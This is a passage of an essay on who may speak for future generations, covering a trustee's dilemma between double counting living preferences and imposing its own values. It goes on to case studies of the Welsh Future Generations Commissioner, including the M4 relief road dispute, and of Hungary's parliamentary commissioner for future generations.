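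Byskov and Hyams derive two practical requirements from this idea. A representative should have lived with the kinds of harm that climate change will bring, because losing a house to a flood differs from reading about one. The representative must also be motivated to speak fairly for future people. Since anyone can feign concern, they rely on psychological evidence that shared experience tends to produce empathy, which tends to produce a wish to help. They conclude that people whom climate change has already harmed are the best candidates.

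One worry is that flood victims will want a sea wall now, paid for with debt that their grandchildren inherit. Byskov and Hyams answer that policies which help present victims often help future ones too, for instance by reducing inequality, and that empathy would restrain the victims. That may often be true, but the sea wall is a case where the two groups' interests conflict. Byskov and Hyams also respond to the opposite complaint, that such representatives would favour the future over the present. They reply that the institution's design should balance the two by setting how much power each side's representatives have, which in the valley means choosing the weight w.

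The comparison with the patient is also limited, because a patient's sister may remember what he said about life support, but no future person has said anything. Byskov and Hyams themselves quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection to arguments from imagined agreement, which is that if a solution is fair, the claim that someone would have agreed to it adds nothing. They take no side on this. If he is right, asking whom the unborn would accept amounts to asking who would consider their interests fairly, and living people still have to judge that. A river may have no point of view, in which case we can't ask whom it would accept.

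Perhaps nobody should claim to represent the absent. *Future generations in democracy* (2015) contains an argument that special representatives violate political equality, may distort debate and undermine the autonomy of the living. On this view, ordinary democratic debate should give impartial consideration to everyone it affects, present or future. The legal philosopher Miklós Könczöl reaches a related position in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy* (2013), arguing that future people hold no actual rights or interests now, but that institutions can build on the concern living people feel for them.

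Both positions avoid the problem of a spokesperson whom nobody appointed. But legislators who consider the unborn must still decide what the unborn need and how much it matters, as a trustee does. They have less time than a trustee to make that judgement, although voters can remove them.

### The dilemma

Könczöl's position points to a difficulty that faces every trustee, however carefully someone chooses them. It runs as follows.

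1. A trustee's judgement of what is good for the absent party either restates what living people already prefer or departs from it.
2. If it restates their preferences, the aggregation scheme has already counted those preferences once. The trustee adds nothing new and gives the people who hold them extra weight.
3. If it departs from their preferences, it rests on values that the living did not supply.
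4. The absent party cannot supply values either.
5. Values that come from neither the living nor the absent party come from the trustee.
6. So a trustee either counts some living people twice or decides by the trustee's own values.

To see the double counting in premise 2, suppose that each of the valley's 30 riverside residents gives the undammed river 7 points, including 2 for the sake of the salmon. The planners' total then already includes 60 points for the salmon. A trustee who merely passes on the residents' concern for the salmon adds those points again.

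That premise fails when the scheme missed the preference. A survey that asks drivers how many minutes a new road would save them will not find out what they want to leave to their grandchildren, and a trustee could be the first to raise it. Könczöl could accept such a trustee. A sceptic could too, but would add that a better survey would make the trustee unnecessary.

A more interesting objection to premise 3 is that people hold principles they have not applied to every case. In a town where everyone agrees that nobody may poison a neighbour's well, the council might plan a waste dump whose lining, an engineer calculates, will fail in two hundred years. No resident has heard of the lining, so none has a preference about it. A trustee who objects to the dump goes beyond the residents' preferences, but it can do so by applying the town's principle to the engineer's finding, without drawing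 on its own tastes.

If the residents turn against the dump once they hear about the lining, the trustee has served as a source of information and needs no weight in the sum. The case is harder if they agree that poisoning wells is wrong but still want the dump because two hundred years is a long time. The trustee must then choose between the principle they profess and the preference they act on. There is a good argument for choosing the principle, but the trustee would be going against the choice the residents have in effect made.

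Shared principles can also fail to settle a question. Most people would agree that a river should have fish in it, but no common principle determines whether half a salmon run is enough. In such cases the dilemma remains, and a defender of trustees has to look for ways to limit the trustee's discretion.

### Ways to limit the trustee's own judgement

The most direct way is for a parliament to write the values down in a public mandate before anyone takes up the post, perhaps after asking citizens what it should contain, as Wales did. The trustee then enforces a promise rather than a preference. *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) describes a record number of constitutions and treaties that commit the living to protect those who come later, but calls those commitments unfulfilled. A trustee who presses a government to keep such a commitment is not inventing a value, and is not counting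 a preference twice either, because the current preference is to break the promise.

A mandate takes the choice of goals away from the trustee, but a text broad enough to cover unforeseen cases leaves much to interpret. Two commissioners can disagree in good faith about whether a reservoir is consistent with "a healthy environment". The text's authority also comes entirely from living people, who can amend it.

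**Protecting a structure.** Dworkin limited the judgement in another way in "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", an essay in his 1985 book *A Matter of Principle*, where he faced a version of the same dilemma. He rejected the economists' approach of basing arts spending on what culture people want, because what they want depends on the culture they grew up in and so cannot settle which culture to pass on. He also refused to let officials decide which pursuits are best. Jack Alexander Hume's *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (2024) quotes him rejecting any policy that assumes looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television.

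Dworkin's solution was to separate the structure of a culture from the particular works in it. The structure is something like a language, in that people share a stock of forms and references that they use to make and understand things. Dworkin thought everyone is better off when this structure is rich, because it offers them ways of life with more complexity and depth. He wanted the living to see themselves as trustees of this richness for future generations. The state may therefore support the conditions in which traditions continue and people innovate, while leaving people to decide what art to make.

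The political philosopher Jonathan Quong objects that art is mostly a private benefit, since galleries and opera houses can charge at the door. Hume answers that an exhibition can also enrich a culture shared by people who never visit it, just as public transport gives cleaner air to people who never ride it. Noël Carroll, a philosopher of art, objects that many other activities enrich a culture too, so the argument does not single out art. Hume thinks it doesn't have to, provided that art is one of the reasonably effective ways to enrich a culture.

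A deeper doubt is whether valuing "complexity and depth" is itself a matter of taste. Someone who wants a simple life in a religious village may see nothing good in having more complicated lives available. Hume allows that Dworkin's version may depend on a disputed view of the good life, and proposes cultural literacy instead, meaning a society's ability to understand its members' different ways of living. People have an interest in understanding their neighbours and being understood by them, whatever they think of art.

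For a minority language, Dworkin's distinction gives a trustee a fairly clear job. The trustee can pay for teachers, a dictionary and a radio station without deciding what the speakers should say or which poems and songs deserve to survive. But the argument may not justify protecting the language at all, because a child of the reed-cutters who grows up speaking only the national language still has a rich and complex language to think in. To save the old language, the trustee has to argue that a variety of languages is part of the structure worth protecting, and then decide how much variety is enough when the money could instead pay for an orchestra.

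It works less well for a river, whose structure is the very thing the valley's two trustees disagreed about.

A more modest mandate would have the trustee defend only a minimum, such as safe drinking water, and leave ideals to politics. The trustee then does not have to guess whether future people will prefer forests or vineyards, since they will need water either way. A minimum can also lead trustees with different tastes to the same decision. If the law forbids any dam that would cut a river's salmon run below 40 per cent of its present size, they must all allow a dam that halves the run, and if the figure is 60 per cent, they must all refuse it. The disputed value judgement is still made, but by whoever sets the figure. A trustee limited to enforcing the 40 per cent rule also could not object while the run shrank from 100 per cent to 41.

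Weiss advises leaving later generations enough variety for whatever values they turn out to have, which suggests protecting options instead of minimums. A river left undammed can still be dammed later, but salmon lost to a dam may never return. A related proposal is to protect the democratic process itself, so that future citizens can make their own decisions. Both aims are attractive because people with very different ideals can share them. But a trustee can't keep every option open, and so still has to decide which ones matter. Leaving the river undammed keeps a choice open for people a century from now, but it may close one for a townsperson who needs the electricity to start a business. Counting the options will not help, because whether a river with salmon and a river with eels are one option or two depends on how much someone cares about fish.

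**Several trustees.** A government can also appoint a panel of trustees who disagree. Setälä notes that future generations will include people with conflicting interests, so a panel may describe them better than one person could. A panel also limits the influence of one member's peculiar views and shows the public where value judgements come in, which a single trustee may hide. The outcome still depends on who picks the members and how the panel combines their views. If two trustees like the valley's moderate one sat with one strict colleague at a combined weight of 40, the river would stay undammed if the panel averaged their scores, but the smaller dam would be built if it took the middle score.

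**Selection by lot.** Drawing trustees at random would stop a government or a lobby from picking them. Manon Revel, in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?*, considers random selection as one way of reforming parliaments that neglect the future, alongside methods that let people put themselves forward or nominate others. A single trustee chosen by lot would still impose their own values. If 30 per cent of citizens hold the strict view of rivers, there is a 30 per cent chance that the trustee will hold it too. With a panel of 101 citizens drawn at random, the chance that most members hold that view falls below one in ten thousand.

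But a large random panel is steady because it resembles the living population, which brings back the first half of the dilemma. The hope is that its members will think differently after months of evidence and argument. Setälä expects such inclusive discussion to help correct mistaken ideas of what future people need, but she is less confident that it will overcome neglect of those needs when the living would have to make a sacrifice. Panel members may also imagine that future people are like themselves, as proxies in experiments often do with the people they represent.

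If anyone affected by a decision can take the trustee to court, the trustee has to give reasons and show evidence. A judge can stop a trustee who relies on a discredited forecast or exceeds the mandate, which provides some of the contestability that O'Neill wanted. Court challenges do less to control whose values shape the decision. Where the mandate can be read two ways, the judge either defers to the trustee's values or brings in others. Ekeli accepts that his constitutional court would gain some lawmaking power in this way. People who can afford lawyers are also more likely to bring a challenge than people like those of Nagarhole, who would have had more need of one than most.

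A parliament can combine a clear mandate, a panel and a court, which leaves any one person with much less discretion than a lone commissioner with a vague brief would have. In a close case, someone must still decide how much loss is acceptable, and under any procedure that decision depends on somebody's values.

### Having no trustee is not neutral either

Defenders of trustees reply that leaving out the trustee gives the river a weight of zero, which is as much a choice as giving it 40. The resulting dam reflects the tastes of the people the scheme happened to count. Critics object to one guardian's fondness for salmon but not to seventy townspeople's fondness for cheap electricity.

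Hume defends arts funding by comparing it to road building. People who dislike galleries may suspect that the money serves someone else's way of life. People who prefer trains can say the same about a motorway through their suburb, but few conclude that the state must stop building roads.

The rejoinder shows that critics cannot win by asking for neutrality, because no arrangement offers it. But the townspeople's taste still has a stronger claim than one guardian's, because they will live with the dam and pay for it, and they can vote out the council that built it. Nor does the absence of a guardian always favour the powerful. The 6,000 people in the forest would have been safer without an official demanding more room for tigers. The fair test is whose values would prevail with the trustee and whose without, and which outcome the losers could more easily overturn.

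### A test for imposition

Every arrangement brings in some values, so finding values in a trustee's work is little evidence that the trustee is imposing them. Imposition is narrower, and three questions are enough to look for it in a real office.

1. Did the office change the outcome, compared with what the decision-makers would otherwise have done?
2. Would another competent person, with the same facts, mandate and powers, have produced a different outcome?
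3. Would that difference have come from the two people's values, and not from skill, effort or their reading of the evidence?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the trustee is imposing its own values. The answer to the second question is no if the mandate is so exact that any trustee would have acted the same way.

The second question is the hardest to answer because each decision is made only once, so we can't see what another trustee would have decided. The best evidence comes from successive holders of the same post who faced similar cases, from split votes on a panel, and from the reasons that trustees publish. Suppose one commissioner stops a reservoir and the next approves a nearly identical one. A new drought forecast could explain the change, if it would have persuaded the first commissioner too. But if both accept the same forecast and disagree only about how much farmland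 a village should lose for the sake of people not yet born, then whether the villagers kept their land depended on who held the post.

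## Wales: a commissioner who advises and reviews

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* set seven goals for Welsh public bodies and created a Future Generations Commissioner to promote them. Two people have held the post, and both have taken a public position on the same motorway. Their positions give some evidence of how far the mandate guides a commissioner and how much depends on the person.

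### Seven goals and five ways of working

The goals are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, and to have cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. The goal for culture and language makes a holistic good part of the law, so a council has to consider the Welsh language even if no resident would lose much by its decline.

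The goals came from legislation rather than from a commissioner. In 2014 Wales held a national conversation called the Wales We Want. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, says this conversation informed the drafting of the Act. The conversation influenced the goals indirectly, since ministers still had to draft a bill and legislators had to pass it. The process gave the goals a broader basis than one official's idea of a good society, although nobody born since 2014 had a say.

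The Act now covers 55 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards and the national museum, as Andrew Minnis of the Senedd's research service explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (2026). Each body sets its own objectives, explains how they will contribute to the goals, and reports on its progress every year. It must also try to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet theirs.

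In doing so it must take account of five "ways of working": balancing short-term needs against long-term ones, trying to prevent problems, considering how its objectives affect the goals and other bodies, collaborating with others, and involving the people its decisions affect.

Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years, after consulting a Senedd committee, and fund the office. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her in March 2023. The commissioner is a trustee, although the Act uses the word "guardian", and can advise, carry out research and publish reports, but cannot overturn a decision or intervene in a planning case. These powers match the version of the valley example in which officials only have to consider the trustee's report.

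### What happens in a section 20 review

The commissioner's strongest power is to review how well a public body is protecting future generations. Sections 20 and 22 of the Act set out the steps for a review.

1. The commissioner chooses a public body, or several to review together.
2. The commissioner examines its objectives, its progress towards them and its use of the five ways of working, taking account of any examination by the Auditor General for Wales, who audits public bodies.
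3. The body must supply any information the commissioner considers relevant, unless another law forbids it.
4. The commissioner may recommend changes to the steps the body is taking or to how it sets its objectives.
5. The commissioner publishes a report and sends a copy to ministers.
6. The body publishes a response to any recommendations.

Accounts differ on what a public body must do with a recommendation. In *Meet the Commissioner*, the commissioner's office, Future Generations Wales, describes "a duty on public bodies to follow our recommendations". Walker told the Senedd committee in November 2025 that bodies had to respond but were "not required to deliver on those recommendations".

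Under section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, a body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it "is satisfied that there is good reason" not to, or chooses an alternative. If it does not follow the recommendation, it must publish its reasons and explain what it will do instead, if anything. The website's description omits the exceptions, and Walker's omits the duty to follow recommendations. A body that ignores a recommendation breaks the law, but one that publishes a plausible reason for not following it probably does not, because the body itself decides whether its reason is good.

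This duty applies only to recommendations from section 20 reviews. The commissioner must also publish a broader report before each Senedd election, but section 22 does not require anyone to follow that report. Walker made 50 recommendations in the 2025 report. One was for the Welsh Government to reserve a growing share of money for preventing problems such as ill health, but the government rejected it.

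Howe was the only commissioner to use the section 20 power in the first ten years, and she used it twice. The first review examined how public bodies buy goods and services, and the second examined how the Welsh Government itself applied the Act. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, told the Senedd in March 2026 that the commissioner's work was a leading factor in a 2023 law on socially responsible procurement. Hutt also said the second review had led directly to an internal reform plan.

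The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews had changed anything. Hutt was assessing her own government's response to criticism. A reform plan is also better evidence that officials responded to the review than that they now make different decisions. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes prompted action, which would not show up in a count of reviews. By November 2026 Walker's office had announced a third review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026).

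### The M4 relief road

The M4 motorway is often congested where it passes Newport, and Welsh politicians had discussed a relief road for about 30 years. The final plan was 23 kilometres of new motorway south of the city. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland landscape drained by a network of ditches called reens. Labour promised the road in its 2016 manifesto under the First Minister, Carwyn Jones, according to the Denbighshire Free Press. A public inquiry began in February 2017 and sat for 83 days.

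Howe had no power to stop the road, so she gave evidence to the inquiry. In her *Summary Proof of Evidence* (2017), she argued that Wales had spent 50 years building roads and should look for other solutions, such as better traffic control and public transport. The road would not help the quarter of households in the area, mostly poorer ones, that had no car. Future generations would also have to repay its cost of roughly £1 billion. She wanted proof that officials had used the five ways of working from the start, instead of adding them later to justify a decision they had already made.

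Her second intervention was about how to weigh gains against losses. The government's barrister had told the inquiry that the Act allowed trade-offs between goals. Howe rejected this in a letter to the inspector, *The M4 Corridor Around Newport Public Local Inquiry* (2017). "One pillar cannot override the others," she wrote, referring to economic, social, environmental and cultural well-being. She wanted officials to weight the four pillars as equally as possible, and also wrote that every decision must improve all four.

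An invented example shows that these rules differ. Suppose officials score how much a road scheme and a public transport scheme would change each pillar.

| | Economic | Social | Environmental | Cultural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | +9 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 8 |
| Public transport | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | 6 |

With equal weights, the road wins by 8 to 6. Howe's second rule requires every pillar to improve, so the road would fail even if its economic score were 900. The rule would also block a hospital on a meadow unless the builders made up for the damage elsewhere, which may be why she stressed mitigation.

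The Act gives her only partial support. It requires public bodies to consider where a step towards one objective "may be detrimental to meeting another", as Howe's own letter noted. Legislators would hardly have asked bodies to consider such conflicts if the Act banned them. Her case is stronger on future generations, because the Act requires bodies to try to meet present needs "without compromising" later people's ability to meet theirs. That sounds more like a limit than a factor to weigh. The government's closing submission still called her suggestions "wholly unwarranted", as Clark (2018) reported in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*.

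The inspector, Bill Wadrup, recommended that the road go ahead and judged it at least sound value for money. His report reached the government in September 2018. Jones had expected to decide before he stepped down that December, but the government was still taking legal advice, according to Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019). His successor, Mark Drakeford, refused permission on 4 June 2019.

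Drakeford (2019), in *Various Schemes and Orders in relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, gave two grounds for his decision and wrote that either was enough. The first was that his cabinet had concluded in April that the cost of the road was unacceptable given the other demands on its budget. Without funding, nobody would build the road in the foreseeable future, so he could not justify forcing landowners to sell.

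His second ground was environmental harm. He gave it more weight than the inspector did, so he would have refused even if the money had been available. He gave "very significant weight" to the damage to protected wildlife sites on the Levels and their reens, and to the permanent harm to the historic landscape.

Drakeford did not mention Howe, and he wrote one short paragraph on his duties under the 2015 Act. He concluded that refusing the road would not breach those duties, and that the Act did not require him to approve a road that nobody was going to build.

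The Future Generations Commissioner welcomed the First Minister's decision to scrap plans for an M4 relief road as brave (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales welcomes 'brave decision by First Minister*, 2019). The Confederation of British Industry called it a "dark day for the Welsh economy" (ITV News, *First Minister scraps plans for an M4 relief road*, 2019).

There is little evidence that the commissioner brought about the decision. The lack of money was enough to stop the road. Drakeford had also replaced Jones as First Minister, and he had left the road out of his leadership manifesto before Jones left. Howe may still have influenced him or his cabinet, since politicians seldom list everyone who changed their minds. But his published reasoning differs from hers. He weighed the road's advantages against its disadvantages, the kind of trade-off she had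 said the Act ruled out, and reached the result she wanted by giving the Levels more weight.

The Gwent Levels are a plausible example of a holistic good, and their landscape clearly counted in the decision. But the inspector's report had already described the harm to them, so the landscape would have been considered even without the commissioner.

### Whether a court can enforce the Act

The courts have not settled the argument over trade-offs and have done little to enforce the Act. Several organisations told the Senedd committee that nobody had successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which campaigns on food policy, cited failed attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets.

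Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, told the committee that some of the Act's duties looked suitable for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. She gave the examples of the duties to take account of the five ways of working and of official guidance. She described these as procedural duties, which limits what a court can do with them.

Hutt said ministers had chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights, but the Act can still help someone win an argument. Wales247 reported that Câr-y-Môr, a seaweed farm, used it to appeal successfully against a short-term licence.

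### What the auditor and the Senedd found

In April 2025 the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, published *No Time to Lose*, his second report on the Act. He found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing both longer-term planning and daily decisions. But some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration, and he said the health system in particular had some way to go. He concluded that overall the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", as BBC News reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

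The government accepted three of Crompton's four recommendations in principle: to plan an evaluation of the Act, to reduce uncertainty about funding, and to rethink how it measures results. It rejected the fourth, on encouraging investment in prevention, arguing that prevention was hard to separate from other spending and that public bodies should control their own budgets. These objections applied more to Walker's proposal than to Crompton's, because Crompton had not insisted on a reserved fund. Crompton also told the Senedd committee that the law largely confined his examinations to how bodies set their objectives, so his work is better evidence about planning than about what happened to people or rivers afterwards.

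The committee took evidence for its own inquiry from May to December 2025 and reported in March 2026. It received 59 written submissions, questioned officials and experts, and heard from nearly 350 citizens through public engagement. Most submissions came from organisations, many of which work with the Act, so the citizens' views were a useful check on theirs.

Nearly 80 per cent of the stakeholders surveyed by Walker's office reported at least a fairly good understanding of the Act. Awareness among the citizens was generally low, though they liked the Act's aims once someone explained them. The Building Communities Trust, a charity, said most local community groups knew little about it.

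Many citizens also felt that public bodies ignored them, despite the duty to involve people. One said the council listened only on minor matters, such as choosing park benches. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University found that public bodies had made only simple changes, or none, to how they involved people. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's vocabulary while working against its aims.

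The committee concluded that there was good practice in places but little change across the whole system. It is hard to say how much of the good practice the Act caused. Howe, the Institute of Welsh Affairs and several others told the inquiry that they could not clearly attribute particular decisions to the Act. Councils and health boards all came under the Act at the same time, so there was no Welsh council outside it to use for comparison. Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living then disrupted everyone's plans.

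The commissioner's small budget, about 5 pence for every £1,000 the public sector spends, is another reason not to expect too much. Calvin Jones, an economist, told the committee that an office with £1.6 million a year was trying to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

### The argument over stronger powers

Critics told the committee that the Act lacked adequate means of enforcement. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, argued that advice had been right for the early years, while public bodies were learning their duties, but was no longer enough. The Welsh Local Government Association complained that the Act had no obvious way to test whether a policy advanced the goals, and no stated consequence if it did not. Various witnesses suggested letting the commissioner issue directions, refer bodies to an ombudsman or take them to court.

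Defenders of the present arrangement included the Welsh NHS Confederation and Vale of Glamorgan Council. They feared that public bodies would stop working with the commissioner and concentrate on avoiding trouble. Some of these defenders had an interest in the outcome because the commissioner would be policing them. Jane Davidson, one of the Act's original proponents, had no such interest. She saw the Act as a constitutional framework and opposed penalties. Two academics added that Israel had given its commissioner the power to delay legislation and then abolished the post after one term.

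Walker described his role as "a promoter not an enforcer" and the weakest type of commissioner in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set and enforce legal standards. Howe broadly supported the existing model too, but wanted commissioners to be able to go to court when a body failed to meet its obligations after a section 20 review. That would be a modest change, since section 22 already makes those obligations legally binding.

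The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and favoured what it called an evolutionary approach. It recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions "contrary to the principles and goals of the Act". This goes further than Howe's proposal. To decide whether a motorway was contrary to the Act's seven broad goals, a court would have to weigh gains in prosperity against the loss of wetland. If the court reviewed only procedure, as Smyth's evidence suggests it might, the new power would mostly lead to better-documented decisions.

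The committee was also worried about funding. Reviews are expensive, and a change in accounting rules had stopped the commissioner from building up reserves to pay for them. Howe said commissioners relied on ministers for the extra money, which is awkward when the commissioner is reviewing the government. The committee wanted an urgent solution, and proposed that the Senedd eventually take over appointing and funding the commissioner.

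It also recommended a rapid government review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and changes in place before the 2030 election, and a new exercise like the Wales We Want by the end of 2029. It called for more attention to prevention, simpler partnerships between public bodies, closer scrutiny of the local boards that coordinate them, and less duplication in reporting.

These recommendations were mostly for the next government. In May 2026 Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, ended Labour's long run in office and formed a minority government. In *Reforming the how of devolved government*, Joe Rossiter of the Institute of Welsh Affairs describes how the new government gave responsibility for implementing the Act to a new Cabinet Minister for Government Effectiveness and the Constitution, Dafydd Trystan Davies. The government also promised a stronger Cabinet Office and plans for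 a national school of government. Another minister, Adam Price, has blamed the Act's difficulties on a lack of training in the kind of government the Act requires.

A school might help with that, but it would not give the commissioner more power or independence. Walker planned to ask the new ministers for a fresh response to his 2025 recommendations by 1 November 2026, according to Future Generations Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

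### Whose values the commissioner brings

The first part of the test for imposition is whether the office changed the outcome. There is no good evidence that it did in the M4 case, so the case does not show that Howe imposed her values on anyone. Personal judgement had its clearest effect in the disagreement between the inspector and Drakeford, the First Minister. Drakeford accepted the inspector's account of the road's advantages, but gave more weight to the damage to the Levels and reached the opposite conclusion on the merits. If he had been a trustee, that would look very much like imposition, but he was an elected politician whose party voters could remove from office.

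Another part of the test is whether a different commissioner would have acted differently. On the motorway, Walker has taken much the same line as Howe. Emily Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* that he urged ministers in October 2026, before a government announcement on the M4, not to "take Wales backwards". The goals may have led both commissioners to the same view, or the Labour-led governments that appointed them may have chosen people with a similar outlook.

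The written goals narrow the choice, since a commissioner who argued for a richer Wales with no Welsh speakers would be defying the mandate. But they don't settle how much of one goal to give up for another when the two conflict. Howe filled that gap with her rule that every pillar must improve. Another commissioner could have accepted the government's reading and told the inquiry that the Act allowed the road. The disagreement might have been purely legal, in which case it would not count as imposition. Howe insisted that her letter was independent of any view on the M4, but seven months earlier she had told the same inquiry that the road was not in future generations' best interests.

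Other positions depend even more on judgement. In his 2025 report, Walker asked every public body to plan for paying the voluntary Real Living Wage, and in November 2026 his office published *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. Both positions are defensible under the Act's goals. But the Act's definition of a prosperous Wales includes "innovative" and "productive" as well as "low carbon", and a different commissioner might have cited the first two words in welcoming the data centres.

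The Act provides one check on this. Before publishing the main report, the commissioner must consult public bodies, businesses, trade unions, voluntary organisations and representatives of residents in every council area. This consultation covers only people alive today. The foreword to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) is written in the voice of a fictional future citizen, "Ameerah", a ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks the people of the 2020s for their bold and difficult decisions.

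For now, a commissioner's values matter less than they might because public bodies can reject the commissioner's recommendations if they give a reason. Ministers' control of the appointment and budget could push a commissioner towards the government's views, although Howe, a former adviser to two First Ministers, still opposed the government's road. If commissioners could go to court, their interpretation of the goals would matter more, and so would the choice of commissioner. Walker's term ends in early 2030. If ministers still make the appointment then, the next commissioner could be the first chosen by a government not led by Labour, with the same seven goals to interpret.

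## Hungary and Israel: offices with power to intervene

In the Welsh debate, two academics cited Israel as a warning that politicians will close an office that can obstruct them. Hungary's first commissioner for future generations could take officials to court, and he lost his independence after less than four years. The two histories differ more than the warning suggests, although Hungary's case also seems to support it.

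### How Hungary got its commissioner

In May 2000, the Hungarian campaign group Védegylet (Protect the Future) published a draft bill for an ombudsman for future generations. László Sólyom, who had been the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court, prepared the bill. He compared future generations to children, who have guardians because they cannot defend their own rights.

Politicians showed little interest at first, so Védegylet and other groups set up a "shadow" ombudsman that November (Debisso and Szabó, 2021, *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*). It took up environmental cases and published annual reports, following the procedures in the bill, which Parliament had not yet passed.

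Éva Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser in the office that was eventually created, writes in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (2010) that a first bill failed because the main opposition party would not support it. A second bill passed two committees in 2006, but the parliamentary term ended before a final vote.

In 2007 Védegylet sought a deal among all five parties in Parliament. The Free Democrats wanted cheap government and objected to another state office, so the deal abolished the post of deputy civil rights commissioner. The main opposition party liked the idea of an ombudsman with strong powers to investigate state authorities. The governing party could hardly object, because two of its members had introduced the original bill. Politics was unusually bitter after the leak of a speech in which the prime minister admitted withholding budget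 information before the election, and the parties wanted to show that they could still agree on something. Védegylet called a press conference straight after the parties' round table, which made it embarrassing for any of them to back out.

Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in late 2007, keeping about 85 per cent of the powers Védegylet had proposed. Sólyom, by then President of Hungary, had the right to nominate the commissioner, but the nominee needed the support of two-thirds of Parliament. Three votes failed, and the parties complained that Sólyom had not consulted them about his candidates. On 26 May 2008 Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for six years.

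### What the commissioner could stop

Fülöp could enter premises and read documents without a court's permission. Anyone could complain to him, and he could open investigations himself. He could not normally take up a case that was already in court or whose final official decision was more than a year old. Some of his powers to act on what he found had much more effect than others.

| Power | Effect on a decision |
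|---|---|
| Recommend a remedy | Criticism only, though the recipient had to reply |
| Comment on bills and local plans, and speak in Parliament | Criticism only |
| Seek suspension of an official decision that looked illegal and threatened irreversible damage | Delay |
| Tell a polluter to stop | A reply, after which he could ask a court to suspend the activity |
| Appeal against an environmental decision, or start or join a court case | A court could annul the decision |
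| Petition the Constitutional Court | The court could annul a law |

Accounts of the suspension power differ. The office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) lists "suspending the execution" of official decisions among the commissioner's measures. Gyula Bándi, who later held the post, writes in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations* that the first office could "veto" such decisions. Tóth Ambrusné writes only that the commissioner could seek suspension. Her version fits an example in the report. Fülöp asked the council that managed state property to pause its reorganisation of regional waterworks while he investigated, and met the objection that the matter was outside his powers.

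On her reading, nothing in the table allowed Fülöp to stop a project on his own authority. He needed a judge to do that, and he seldom went to court. By the time of the report, he had joined four cases and started one.

Ministries also bypassed him. The law entitled him to help shape Hungary's position in European Union negotiations, but the government never sent him the papers. The minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office refused repeated requests for documents about income from selling emission rights. Some bills reached him too late for useful comment.

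### A power plant among the vineyards and a radar on a hill

Tokaj is a wine region in north-eastern Hungary and a World Heritage site, listed for a landscape shaped by centuries of wine growing. A company planned a straw-fired power plant in the town of Szerencs, in the protective zone around the site. Such a landscape is plausibly a holistic good, and energy crops could erode it one field at a time.

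After a civic group complained, Fülöp investigated. He concluded that growing fuel for the plant would endanger traditional wine growing and the landscape. He also found that the plan conflicted with the site's management plan, that the town had skipped a required environmental assessment, and that no authority had considered the effect on the World Heritage site.

The supervising authority rejected Fülöp's recommendations and a court sided with the authority, so the landscape around Szerencs got no protection from the plant. But the investigation had also shown that Hungary was not properly applying the World Heritage Convention, the treaty that protects such places. Fülöp recommended a new law, and the culture ministry agreed and brought his office into the drafting. According to the commissioner's report, a separate dispute over the demolition of historic buildings in Budapest's District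 7 helped speed up the law, whose stricter rules stood to benefit other sites.

In the second case, the defence ministry wanted to build a military radar on a hill called Tubes, above the city of Pécs. The site lay within the protective zone of an underground source of drinking water for 160,000 people. The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled that a special law for military construction overrode the rules protecting water sources. Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court annulled the building licence. The ministry could have applied again, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not go on Tubes.

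Fülöp probably changed the outcome here. Residents had also protested and litigated for years, but the lower court had ruled for the radar before he asked for the review. It is hard to call this imposition, because the dispute was about which of two laws took priority, and a commissioner who did not care about the hill could have made the same argument.

### Complaints, money and taste

The office had a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, two biologists, two economists, an engineer and a doctor. Its budget was 266.8 million forints in 2009 and 259.2 million in 2010, a little under €1 million a year at the exchange rates of the time.

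By the end of 2009 the office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. In 37 cases Fülöp issued a formal statement, and in 26 he found that someone had acted improperly. The office itself estimated that authorities accepted its arguments and changed their decisions in about half the cases. Many of the cases were modest, such as those about an unlicensed landfill, a noisy fibreboard factory and a city's vague plan for dealing with smog.

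Most complainants had a present grievance, even though the office represented future generations. In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp explained that his approach was "more pragmatic than philosophical". He thought that local communities knew their environmental problems best and that open discussion would filter out selfish and short-sighted interests.

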